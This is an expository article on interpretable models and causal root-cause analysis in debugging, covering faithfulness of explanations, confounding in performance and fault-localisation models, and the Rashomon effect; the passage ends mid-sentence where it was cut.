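# Interpretable Models and Root-Cause Explanations in Debugging

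## Interpretable models, root causes and faithful explanations

An interpretable model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose structure a person can read to see how it reaches an output, without a separate explanation tool. Engineers use such models in debugging to find and fix the causes of system failures. They fit a model to records of good and bad behaviour, look up which inputs matter, and fix those. This sometimes works, but a reader can follow every step of the model's arithmetic correctly and still identify the wrong cause.

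No single definition of interpretability covers every field. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what people already know about the domain. The main types of interpretable model differ in what the reader examines.

- A linear formula multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. The reader looks at the sign and size of each coefficient.
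- A decision tree puts each case through a series of yes-or-no tests. The reader follows the branch that the case took.
- A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one plotted curve per input. The reader finds the input's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical one.
- A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts concepts with human names and then computes its output from them. The reader looks at the value and weight of each concept, though a concept's value can carry information that its name leaves out.

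Rudin gives a complete model, similar to a decision tree, that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules have error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that has more than 130 factors.

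A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after someone has trained a model too complicated to read. Rudin objects that if the explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would be the original model, and nobody would need the complicated one. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs can misdescribe how the model produces them. Since criminal history and age correlate with race in the arrest data, an explaining model could reproduce a risk score's predictions with a rule about race even if the score never uses race. An engineer who relies on such an explanation has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

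*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) raises similar doubts about the tools people use to explain language models. A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, can show that a piece of information is present there, but not that the network uses it. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, may be unrelated to the computation that produces the answer.

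One use of interpretable models in debugging is as diagnostic models, which engineers fit to measurements of another system to explain its failures. Rudin worked on such models for New York City's electrical grid, using trouble tickets, inspection results and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. The choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models and reprocessing the data helped far more, because it exposed errors in the dataset and false assumptions about where the data came from. In cloud computing, the diagnostic model can be a causal graph, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) evaluates nine methods for inferring causal relations and twenty-one for diagnosing failures in applications made up of many small services.

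A deployed model, by contrast, is itself the system in use, and the failure that needs explaining is one of its own bad outputs, such as a low risk score for a very sick patient. The model's arithmetic produced that failure, so an exact reading of the arithmetic is very useful. A diagnostic model only describes a mechanism that lies elsewhere, in the cables or the code.

### What makes a cause a root cause

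Engineers define a root cause by what would happen without it. According to NASA's *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards* (2019), the unexpected event would not have occurred if the root cause had been absent. Duphily (2014), in *Root Cause Investigation Best Practices Guide*, a manual for US space programmes, similarly defines it as the ultimate cause or causes whose elimination would have prevented the failure from recurring.

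In an example from NASA, a circuit board shuts down into safe mode during a test because a current indicator has passed its limit of 5 amperes. The current rose because a ceramic capacitor had cracked and metal had migrated across the crack, which destroyed the capacitor's insulation resistance. The capacitor cracked because its ceramic was weak and someone had touched up the part by hand with a soldering iron. The root causes are a process problem at the capacitor's manufacturer and poorly defined procedures for manual touch-up.

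Asking whether the failure would have happened without each condition does not by itself identify the root cause in this chain. A sound capacitor would have kept the board running, but so would a higher current limit, which would have been riskier. NASA therefore adds a stopping rule that defines the root cause as the point after which asking another "why" would no longer be meaningful. Investigators still have to use some judgement about where to stop.

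Correcting a symptom, by contrast, leaves the failure in place. The usual example is a barometer. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the needle predicts the storm well, but turning the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Turning it by hand is an intervention, which means deliberately setting one variable and observing what changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* adds that the change has to be "surgical", meaning that it can affect the outcome only through the suspected cause. An experimenter who set the needle to match the air pressure would still see the needle and the storm go together, and couldn't tell from this whether the needle causes the storm.

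In software, many events accompany a failure without causing it. Fariha, Nath and Meliou (2020), in *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging*, studied an intermittent crash in Npgsql, a library that connects programs to the PostgreSQL database. The root cause was a race between threads over an array index, which occasionally sent one thread past the end of the array. They first ran statistical debugging, which compares logs of successful and failed runs and lists the events associated with failure. Of the fourteen events it listed, only three were causally related to the crash. The others were symptoms or happened to occur alongside the root cause. An entry such as "this method returned null" is easy to read, but that didn't help identify which events were causal.

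### From a readable model to a correct diagnosis

Interpreting a model reveals the root cause of a failure only if the explanation matches what the model computes, the model matches the system that failed, and the reader concludes no more than the explanation supports. Interpretability by itself guarantees only the first condition.

People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model by how good the explanation looks. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if people find it convincing. They imagine a tool that is supposed to highlight the words behind a text model's decisions, but highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions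 with the tool, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model works. They would not help an engineer find the cause of an error. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject both human ratings and users' success at a task as evidence of faithfulness.

Rudin argues for interpretable models because they provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes. This is hard to dispute for a list of three rules, since the explanation and the model are the same thing. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious and treat inherent interpretability as a claim that someone has to verify. Their example is attention, the weights a language network uses to combine its input words. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

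The two positions are easier to reconcile when we consider how much of the model a person reads. Attention weights are one component of a network whose other layers remain opaque. Rudin's argument applies in full when a person can take in the whole model, which size alone can prevent. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted a GAM with more than 4,000 terms to hospital readmission records. They explained it by showing the six largest contributions to risk for each of three patients, and acknowledged that six terms could not give a complete explanation. An excerpt from a readable model is also an approximation, so it makes sense to apply the graded standard that Jacovi and Goldberg recommend and ask how faithful the excerpt is and for which cases.

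Whether the model matches the system is a separate matter. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, came close to this question through Shapley values, a rule from game theory that divides a model's output among its inputs. To credit an input, the method compares the model's expected output with and without knowledge of that input's value. The analyst has to decide what to assume about the inputs that are still unknown. One option is to break the statistical ties between inputs. For a linear formula, the credit for input *i* is then

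φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

or the coefficient times the input's distance from its average. An input that the formula ignores gets no credit. The other option is to keep the ties, so that credit spreads among inputs that correlate. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear formula for five-year mortality that left out body mass index. With the ties kept, body mass index received credit anyway, because it correlates with inputs that the formula does use.

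Chen and colleagues argue that the right option depends on the purpose. For the deployed-model case, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and let hypothetical applicants set their highest-ranked inputs to the average, one after another. Predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the method that breaks the ties, as one would expect, because only inputs in the model's formula can change its prediction. They call this kind of explanation "true to the model". For the diagnostic case, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise, and fitted a sparse linear model. The method that keeps the ties recovered more of the 40 genes, and they call its explanations "true to the data".

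An explanation that is true to the data may still not be true to the system, because it may not describe what actually produces the behaviour. Making better use of correlations could improve results in the gene experiment because the response was built from genes in the dataset. If a cause was never measured, a method that divides credit among the measured inputs cannot assign any to it.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

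In the mid-1990s a large project in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. A less accurate system that learned if-then rules surprised the project's members with a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that the care worked so well that these patients died less often than the general population. The project chose logistic regression, a kind of linear formula, over the neural networks.

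Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They fitted a GAM with a few additional terms for pairs of inputs, and it contained the asthma pattern. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived, was 0.857, slightly higher than 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

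Nothing is wrong with the explanation as an account of the model. Each term contributes a risk score, the scores add up to a total *s*, and the predicted probability of death is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A baseline score of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point would raise that risk to about 23%. The asthma term subtracts from the total, so a reader who concludes from its plot that the model lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma has understood the model correctly.

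The model also matches its data, since patients with asthma really did die less often under the care they received. With T for treatment, the pattern in the records is

P(death | asthma) = Σₜ P(death | asthma, T = t) · P(T = t | asthma)

and on Caruana and colleagues' account most of the weight in that sum falls on intensive care. The hospitals needed a different quantity: the probability of death for a patient with asthma whom doctors send home. The model does not estimate it, because none of the 46 inputs records treatment. (For the same reason the dataset cannot confirm the intensive-care account, plausible as it is.) The prediction was accurate for hospitals as they then worked. Had they acted on it, they would have withdrawn the care that made it accurate.

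A reader who concludes that "asthma protects against pneumonia" is therefore adding a causal interpretation. Caruana and colleagues warn that the plots are so easy to read that it is tempting to interpret them causally, even though they are based on correlation. Adding or removing an input and retraining the model would change some of the remaining curves.

Whether the asthma term counts as a root cause depends on which failure one is debugging. If the failure is the model's dangerously low risk score for a patient with asthma, the term is a cause, because setting it to zero removes the reduction in the score. The term can in turn be traced to training records that omit treatment. But if someone uses the model to diagnose why some pneumonia patients survive, the same term is misleading because it attributes the benefit of intensive care to asthma.

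Reading the model still exposed the problem before anyone used the model on patients, and it made the repair simple. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because each term averages zero over the training patients, deleting one does not bias the model's predictions overall. Redrawing the term replaces the data with a clinician's judgement, which seems right where the data describe the wrong situation, though the new curve is only as good as that judgement. The project's members could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but decided against it because it was hard to know what else might need correcting. In the GAM, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two suspect terms that the original project had missed, also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because such patients also receive earlier or more aggressive care.

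The asthma term was faithful to the model, and a reader could tell it was misleading only by knowing enough medicine to find it implausible. An equally misleading term with the expected sign would have attracted no attention. Even when a curve looks odd, the reason may be unclear. In the same model, risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest retirement and its effect on health insurance as the reason for the earlier jump. For the later one, they consider a change in how doctors treat the very old, or an artefact of the model, and leave the matter to further analysis. Confounding affects software measurements too, and an engineer who finds an unexpected coefficient on a configuration option may have nothing as firm as the medical knowledge about asthma to check it against.

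## How confounding makes a readable model name the wrong cause

When engineers fit a formula to performance logs, an input can get a coefficient of the wrong sign if the formula leaves out a confounder, a variable that influences both the input and the performance. Confounders are common in computer systems because the software changes many of its own settings while it runs.

### A worked example with a cache

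A cache is a small, fast memory. A cache miss occurs when a program needs data that the cache does not hold and has to fetch it from slower memory. More misses should therefore lower throughput, the amount of work finished per second. The cache policy is the rule for choosing which data to discard when the cache is full. Suppose an engineer has four log entries, two from policy P and two from policy Q.

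| Policy | Misses | Throughput | Predicted from misses alone | Predicted from misses and policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 50 | 43 | 50 |
| P | 20 | 40 | 54 | 40 |
| Q | 40 | 90 | 76 | 90 |
| Q | 50 | 80 | 87 | 80 |

The engineer first ignores the policy and fits a straight line to all four entries:

throughput = 32 + 1.1 × misses

The line accounts for about 71% of the variation in throughput (R² ≈ 0.71), which looks like a good fit. An engineer who follows it would try to increase cache misses, expecting ten more misses to raise throughput by 11. But under either policy, ten more misses reduce throughput by 10.

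Now the engineer adds the policy, with Q equal to 1 under policy Q and 0 under policy P:

throughput = 60 − misses + 70 × Q

This formula fits every entry exactly and reverses the advice. The engineer should reduce misses and use policy Q.

The first line goes wrong because misses vary much more between the two policies than within either one. Average misses rise from 15 under P to 45 under Q, while average throughput rises from 45 to 85, a slope of 40/30, or 4/3. Within each policy the slope is −1. The fitted line averages these two slopes, weighting each by its share of the variation in misses, which is 90% between policies and 10% within them:

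0.9 × 4/3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.1

The same result follows from what the line leaves out. In these logs, each additional miss raises the fitted value of Q by 0.03, and Q is worth 70 units of throughput. The coefficient on misses absorbs that contribution:

−1 + 70 × 0.03 = 1.1

The error equals the effect of the missing variable multiplied by how closely that variable tracks the input. Collecting more logs with the same pattern would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce this error.

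A trend that reverses when an analyst splits the data into groups is called Simpson's paradox, and the reversal alone doesn't show which trend to act on. The second formula correctly shows whether to reduce misses if the policy influences both misses and throughput. But suppose a resource manager switches the system to Q whenever misses pass 30. Raising misses from 20 to 40 would then trigger the switch and increase throughput from 40 to 90, so the first formula would have the right sign. The four log entries are identical in both cases, so the engineer has to find out why the policy changed to choose between the formulas.

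Siebert (2022), in *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering*, a review of 25 papers, sets out the general method for the case where a common cause C influences both a suspected cause T and an outcome Y. In a causal graph, this creates a "back-door" path, T ← C → Y, which links T and Y even if T has no effect on Y. If C is the only confounder, the analyst can close the path with this calculation:

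P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ꜀ P(Y | T = t, C = c) · P(C = c)

do(T = t) means that someone sets T to the value t. The calculation weights each value of C by how common it is overall. In the raw logs, the weight is instead P(C = c | T = t), the frequency of that value among cases where T = t. For instance, every cache entry with at least 40 misses came from policy Q, so the benefit of a good policy appears to come from high misses.

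### Performance formulas on two machines

The cache example simplifies one from *Unicorn* (Iqbal, Krishna and colleagues, 2022). The paper's measurements showed throughput rising with cache misses, but the system had automatically changed its cache policy while they were being taken. Within each of the four policies, throughput fell as misses rose. But the most influential term in the formula fitted to the combined data was 0.16 × cache misses.

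Formulas like this are performance-influence models, which predict a program's speed or energy use from its configuration options and their interactions. Their general form is

f(c) = β₀ + Σᵢ φ(oᵢ) + Σᵢ‥ⱼ φ(oᵢ‥oⱼ)

where c is a configuration, β₀ is a baseline, the first sum has a term for each selected option, and the second has a term for each selected combination of options. An engineer can see at a glance which term is largest, and Iqbal and colleagues describe these models as the standard approach in industry.

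Iqbal and colleagues tested how well regression formulas hold up on different hardware, using Deepstream, a system that decodes video streams and detects and tracks objects in them. They varied 27 software, 22 operating-system and 4 hardware options. They measured throughput and energy use for 2,461 configurations on two NVIDIA computer boards, Xavier and TX2, and recorded 288 system events such as cache misses. They fitted the formulas by adding and removing terms step by step.

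Only 15 terms appeared in the formulas for both boards. Seven were single options, such as CPU frequency and video bitrate, and eight were interactions. Iqbal and colleagues judged this too few for the size of the formulas, and the coefficients of the shared terms also changed from one board to the other. Iqbal and colleagues illustrated the problem in a talk with two short formulas for Deepstream. The one for TX2 was

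throughput = 5.1 × bitrate + 2.5 × batch size + 12.3 × bitrate × batch size

and the one for Xavier was

throughput = 2 × bitrate + 1.9 × batch size + 1.8 × buffer size + 0.5 × padding + 5.9 × bitrate × buffer size + 6.2 × bitrate × padding + 4.1 × bitrate × buffer size × padding

The largest term in the TX2 formula, the interaction between bitrate and batch size, does not appear in the Xavier formula. An engineer who tuned the system on TX2 would concentrate on batch size, then find that buffer size and padding seemed to matter more on Xavier.

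Iqbal and colleagues also compared the order of the coefficients on the two boards using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.07 (p = 0.73) for the regression formulas and 0.49 (p = 0.76) for their causal model. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if the two orders were unrelated. Neither p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so these figures do not establish that the causal model preserved the order of its coefficients or that the regression formulas lost theirs. Showing that one kind of model is more stable than the other would require testing the difference between the two correlations.

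The causal model's printed p-value of 0.76 is also hard to reconcile with its correlation of 0.49. The standard test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for that correlation with 15 terms, and about 0.5 even with only four. The 0.76 may be a misprint or come from a different calculation.

The prediction errors are better evidence. Iqbal and colleagues report that the causal model's error and number of terms changed little between the boards, while the regression model's changed considerably. Still, a wrong coefficient can stay stable if the same confounder affects both boards, and real differences in hardware can change a correct one. Correlated inputs can also lead the fitting procedure to select different terms for each board.

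How the data were collected also matters. In *CADET*, a predecessor of Unicorn, Iqbal, Krishna and colleagues (2020) set configuration options to random values when collecting their initial data. Nothing else in the system can influence a randomly chosen value, so confounding cannot explain a misleading coefficient on that option. Confounding remains possible for events that nobody sets, such as cache misses, and for settings that the system changes itself. In CADET's main example, latency (the delay before a result) appears to rise as the graphics processor's allowance for memory growth increases. But within each level of swap memory, which a resource manager may reallocate during a run, latency falls as the allowance increases.

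### How Unicorn learns a causal graph

Unicorn replaces the single formula with a causal graph that links options to system events and system events to performance. In the part of the Deepstream graph that Iqbal and colleagues show, for example, bitrate and buffer size affect the number of branch misses (wrong guesses by the processor about which instructions come next). Iqbal and colleagues describe how the program builds the graph:

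1. It connects every pair of variables, except where engineers have ruled out a link. One such rule is that configuration options do not cause each other.
2. It removes links between variables that statistical tests find to be independent.
3. It uses the pattern of dependence and independence to work out the direction of some of the remaining links. If two variables are independent until the analyst holds a third fixed, for example, arrows run from both of them into the third. Other links may indicate a hidden common cause or have no clear direction.
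4. It resolves the unclear links with a method based on entropy, a measure of unpredictability, that also searches for hidden variables.

Unicorn then looks for paths that lead from an option or event to the performance problem. For each path, it estimates how much setting each variable to a different value would change the next one, averages these effects, and keeps the highest-ranking paths. It then estimates the effects of hypothetical changes on those paths, such as how likely throughput is to exceed 40 frames per second if the buffer size is 6,000. It tries the most promising change on the real system, and if the problem persists, it adds the new measurement to its data and updates the graph.

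Iqbal and colleagues tested Unicorn on Deepstream, three other machine-learning systems, a video encoder and a database. They compared it with four debugging tools (CBI, DD, EnCore and BugDoc) and two tools that search for the best configuration (SMAC and PESMO). Unicorn was better at finding effective repairs for performance faults. They report that it also identified root causes accurately, improved performance more and worked much faster. Its models remained useful when the workload changed, and the method scaled to systems with 500 options.

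Iqbal and colleagues found that, on faults affecting one performance measure, CADET was up to 13% more accurate than the next-best debugging method based on machine learning, produced up to 32% more improvement and was up to 13 times faster. These are its best results, so the typical advantage was smaller. In a case study from NVIDIA's user forum, CADET took 24 minutes to find a repair 14% better than the one experts had recommended.

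That is a useful saving for engineers. Iqbal and colleagues studied 47 problems on the forum, and 61% of the performance issues took more than a week to resolve. One user moved a program to a board with twice the computing power, but it ran more slowly. After two days of discussion, the user learned that the compilation flags, clock speeds and fan settings were all wrong. The fan mattered because the board slows its processors to avoid overheating.

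Good repairs are only indirect evidence that a causal graph is correct. Unicorn measures a proposed change before accepting it, so if a wrong arrow in the graph leads to a bad change, it can try a different one.

### Correct code that looks suspicious

Statistical debugging, which listed mostly non-causal events for the Npgsql crash, is vulnerable to the same error. Many versions score lines of code, or conditions in the code, by how strongly they are associated with failure. Baah analysed such scores in the doctoral dissertation *Statistical causal analysis for fault localization* and concluded that they find the program elements most associated with failures, not the causes.

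Suppose a team runs 100 tests. Twenty reach a faulty condition, and ten of those fail. No other tests fail. A correct line of code runs only in the 16 tests where the condition is true, and eight of those fail. The failure rate is therefore 50% when the line runs but only about 2% (2 of 84 tests) when it doesn't, so the line looks highly suspicious. Among the tests that reach the faulty condition, however, the failure rate is 50% whether or not the line runs (8 of 16 and 2 of 4), so the line has no effect on failure.

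Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010), in *Causal inference for statistical fault localization*, proposed a correction that makes this second comparison. They took the program's dependence graph, which shows which statements control or supply data to others, and treated it as a causal graph. For each line of code, they fitted a regression of the form

failure = α + τ × (line runs) + β × (controlling statement runs)

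and used τ as the line's suspicion score. For the correct line in the example, τ is 0 and β is 0.5. The approach has an advantage over learning a graph from logs because the program itself shows which statements control which.

The correction still needs suitable tests. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold point out in *Matching Test Cases for Effective Fault Localization* that each statement needs some tests that run it and some that don't, and that the two groups should otherwise run similar parts of the program. If the correct line had run in all twenty tests, no regression could have separated its effect from the condition's.

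Gore and Reynolds (2012) later extended the correction to methods that rank conditions, in *Reducing confounding bias in predicate-level statistical debugging metrics*. *Inforence* (2017) extended it to treat the statements that supply data to a line as confounders, as well as those that control whether the line runs.

*Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques* (Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski, 2021) shows how confounding affected the search for a real bug in Closure, Google's JavaScript compiler. A programmer had written "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", so some error messages did not mark the right column. Two of the 6,050 tests failed. Two standard scoring methods, Ochiai and D-Star, gave the faulty condition the same score as 23 other items and ranked it 17th, probably because everything inside the branch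 it controlled looked equally suspicious. The paper's method, UniVal, which adjusts for confounders and also uses the values of variables, ranked the faulty condition fifth overall and first among conditions.

They then removed the faulty condition from the list of confounders for a correct loop condition nearby. The correct condition's score rose from 0.001 to 0.01, as one would expect from confounding. But it overtook the faulty condition's score only because that score fell from 0.086 to 0.005 at the same time. UniVal fits a separate model for each condition, so changing the loop condition's model should not have lowered the faulty condition's score.

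In a larger comparison of 800 faulty versions of 17 programs, Küçük and colleagues counted how often each method placed a fault among its ten most suspicious items.

| Method | Faults in the top ten (of 800) | Average share of code to inspect before finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| UniVal | 675 | 10% |
| Baah and colleagues' regression, modified | 606 | 16% |
| D-Star | 521 | 18% |
| Ochiai | 518 | 17% |

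The modified regression also adjusts for the variables a statement uses, and Küçük and colleagues consider it a notable improvement on the original. It put 88 more faults in the top ten than Ochiai did, though 48 of those came from Closure. On average it barely reduced the amount of code to inspect, and for one mathematics library it doubled that amount from 11% to 22%. UniVal did better on both measures, but it also used more information, so adjusting for confounders may account for only part of its lead.

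### Whether adding the missing variable solves the problem

In the cache example, adding the policy to the formula corrected the coefficient on misses. This one correction does not show that confounding comes only from incomplete data, or that a formula with enough inputs would be safe.

Someone has to know about the missing variable and have measured it. Siebert notes that a causal analysis may be unreliable if it leaves out an unknown confounder, and that some influences in software engineering, such as developer experience, are hard to measure. An engineer can't tell from the first cache formula that the policy is missing. Iqbal and colleagues noticed the problem in their own measurements because they knew what to expect, as did the readers who noticed the asthma term.

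Adding variables can also create errors, for example when the suspected cause influences an added variable. If the cache policy influences misses, the second formula gives the right coefficient for misses but can mislead an engineer who wants to know the effect of switching policies. Its policy coefficient of 70 compares P and Q at the same number of misses. But Q also causes 30 more misses on average, which reduce throughput by 30, so switching from P to Q raises throughput by only 40.

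*Inference of Component Effect on System Performance* (2026) uses a causal graph to study how processors affect benchmark results, and it includes a similar case. Compiler flags affect performance only through the binary, the program that the compiler produces. An analyst who compares processors should hold the binary fixed, because different binaries would distort the comparison. But an analyst who held it fixed while studying the flags would find no effect.

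Whether such an adjustment is a mistake depends on the question. Siebert describes the intensive care in the pneumonia records as a confounding factor, though strictly it was a consequence of asthma. Adjusting for it would still have made sense, because the hospitals needed to know the risk without that care.

CADET's swap-memory example is harder to interpret. Iqbal and colleagues separate the data by swap memory to correct a misleading trend, as one would for a confounder. But they also write that memory growth affects latency through swap memory. If so, holding swap memory fixed removes part of the effect an engineer would want to measure.

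A different error arises when the added variable is a consequence of two separate causes. Imagine that an alert goes off if either verbose logging or heavy traffic fills a disk. Heavy traffic reduces throughput from 100 to 60, and verbose logging has no effect on it. If each condition is present half the time, independently of the other, a regression on logging alone correctly gives it a coefficient of zero. Adding the alert produces

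throughput = 100 + 20 × logging − 40 × alert

and an engineer who reads this formula would turn on verbose logging to speed up the system. The explanation is that when the alert goes off without verbose logging, traffic must be heavy. When it goes off with verbose logging, traffic is heavy only half the time, so average throughput is higher. Causal graphs show the alert as a collider, a variable with arrows running into it from both causes. Engineers can make the same mistake without adding any variable if they collect logs only when an alert goes off.

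Adding more inputs is therefore not always better, and with 288 recorded events, as in Deepstream, there are many chances to add the wrong one. Choosing the right inputs requires assumptions about which variables influence which. *Causal Software Engineering* (2026), a research roadmap, recommends that engineers state these assumptions explicitly and treat changes to a system as interventions. If engineers draw the assumptions as a graph, they can also partly test them against the data, because the graph implies that certain variables should be independent. The test is only partial because different graphs can imply the same independences. In the cache example, an arrow from policy to misses and an arrow from misses to policy fit the four entries equally well.

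Learning the graph from data doesn't remove this difficulty. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* reports that all nine methods it tested for learning causal graphs got significantly worse as the graphs grew, and that future methods need to handle the direction of arrows better. A reversed arrow can turn a confounder into a consequence, which changes the adjustment an engineer should make.

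Learned graphs can still help narrow a search. *Graphical Causal Reasoning for Root Cause Analysis in Cloud Networks* (Chraim, Janzing and Evans, 2026) describes one built at Amazon Web Services for network incidents. The researchers first grouped events by time and location to reduce the number of variables. To decide whether one kind of event leads to another, they used conditional independence tests and Granger causality, which tests whether the history of one series improves predictions of another. Each arrow has a probability that depends on the delay between the two events, so an engineer can follow the graph from a symptom back to likely causes.

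The system included the correct root cause in its answer for 30 of 35 real incidents and matched the correct answer exactly in 26. With so few incidents, the long-run rate for including the correct cause could plausibly be between about 70% and 94%. Granger causality is also open to confounding. If an unrecorded power fault disables one device immediately and another a minute later, the first failure will predict the second, and the graph may show an arrow between the devices even though repairing the first would not have prevented the second from failing.

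## How correlated inputs let equally accurate models name different causes

A formula can point to the wrong cause even when engineers have measured every relevant variable, including all confounders. This happens when two inputs rise and fall together so closely that engineers cannot tell their effects apart in the logs.

Suppose an engineer wants to know why a server responds slowly, and logs the queue length and the request rate. After rescaling, the two values are equal in every log entry. Only queue length affects delay, which the engineer measures from its average:

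delay = 2 × queue length

Since request rate always equals queue length in the logs, the engineer can move any part of the 2 onto request rate without changing a single prediction. The formula

delay = a × queue length + b × request rate

fits every entry exactly whenever a + b = 2. Four of these formulas are:

| Coefficient on queue length | Coefficient on request rate | Predicted change in delay if request rate falls by 1 and queue length stays fixed |
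|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | −3 | +3 |

The engineer then tries this intervention on a test server, and delay does not change. Only the formula in the top row predicts that result, and nothing in the logs favoured it over the others. (On the live server, fewer requests would probably shorten the queue and so reduce delay. Request rate might then be the root cause, acting through queue length, but none of the four formulas shows this either.)

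The formula the engineer sees depends on the fitting procedure. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. With a + b = 2, that sum is smallest when a and b are both 1, so ridge regression splits the credit evenly, giving half to an input with no effect of its own. The lasso penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes, which tends to produce formulas with few inputs. But that sum is 2 for every split without a negative coefficient, so the penalty does not favour queue length over request rate. The lasso may keep either one, perhaps because of the order of the columns. In real logs, the wrong input can even fit better, for instance if the server measures its queue less precisely than it counts requests.

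### What correlation does to a coefficient's sign and size

Two inputs rarely match perfectly, but a strong correlation still makes their coefficients unreliable. The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures by how much. For two inputs with correlation ρ, it is

VIF = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

When two inputs have a correlation of ρ = 0.95, the variance inflation factor (VIF), 1/(1 − ρ²), is about 10. The variance of each coefficient's estimate is therefore about ten times what it would be without the correlation, and the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error, is about 3.2 times as large. With more inputs, R² replaces ρ² in the formula, where R² is the share of one input's variation that the other inputs can predict.

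Suppose each coefficient in the queue example would have a standard error of 0.5 if the inputs were uncorrelated. At ρ = 0.95, the standard error rises to 1.6. If the true coefficient on queue length is 2, its estimates would then mostly fall between −1.1 and 5.1, and about one in ten would have the wrong sign. If the true coefficient on request rate is 0, about one estimate in five would be above 2 or below −2. When one coefficient is estimated too high, the other is usually estimated too low by a similar amount, so their sum still has a standard error of only about 0.5.

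More data helps here, unlike in the cache example, where a confounder biased the coefficient. Ten times as many log entries would make up for a VIF of 10. But if the inputs are perfectly correlated, the VIF is infinite and no number of entries is enough.

### The Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many different models that describe the same data equally well, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, define a Rashomon set as all the models of a given type whose error, plus any penalty for complexity, is at most some threshold ε:

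R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) + penalty(f) ≤ ε }

Here F is the type of model, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. In the queue example, the set contains every formula with a + b = 2. Correlated inputs are only one source of such sets. *VAR* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that noisy data lead to large Rashomon sets and that finite data inevitably make several models look equally good.

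Models in a Rashomon set can give different predictions for the same case, or the same prediction while relying on different inputs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the second situation decision-basis multiplicity. It is the harder problem for debugging because an engineer who compares only the models' outputs will not notice it.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no method of ranking correlated inputs by importance can have all of these properties:

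- It is faithful, meaning that the ranking matches the importance of the inputs in the model.
- It is stable, meaning that retraining the model does not change the ranking.
- It is complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order.

Suppose queue length matters more than request rate in one model, and less in another that is equally good. A complete ranking must put one input above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of the models. Caraker and colleagues checked this proof with the proof assistant Lean.

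The imbalance in a single model's ranking depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. For this method, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the importance of the favoured input and that of its twin. This equals the VIF, though they had to adjust it to match experiments. For the lasso, the ratio is infinite because the model drops one input altogether. In a random forest, which averages many separately grown trees, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows. Caraker and colleagues also found unstable importance rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

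Models that perform equally well may no longer do so when conditions change. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) examined policies, which are rules for choosing a series of actions. Formal checks confirmed that the policies behaved identically, although they relied on different inputs. They diverged once conditions differed from those in training. The queue formulas would also diverge if a new load balancer shortened the queue without changing the request rate. Delay would fall, but the formula that uses only request rate would predict no change.

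### Contradictory curves at the same accuracy

Generalized additive models show the problem clearly because readers can compare their curves side by side. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained GAMs with nine different algorithms on ten datasets. Four of the algorithms had almost the same average AUC, from 0.864 to 0.866:

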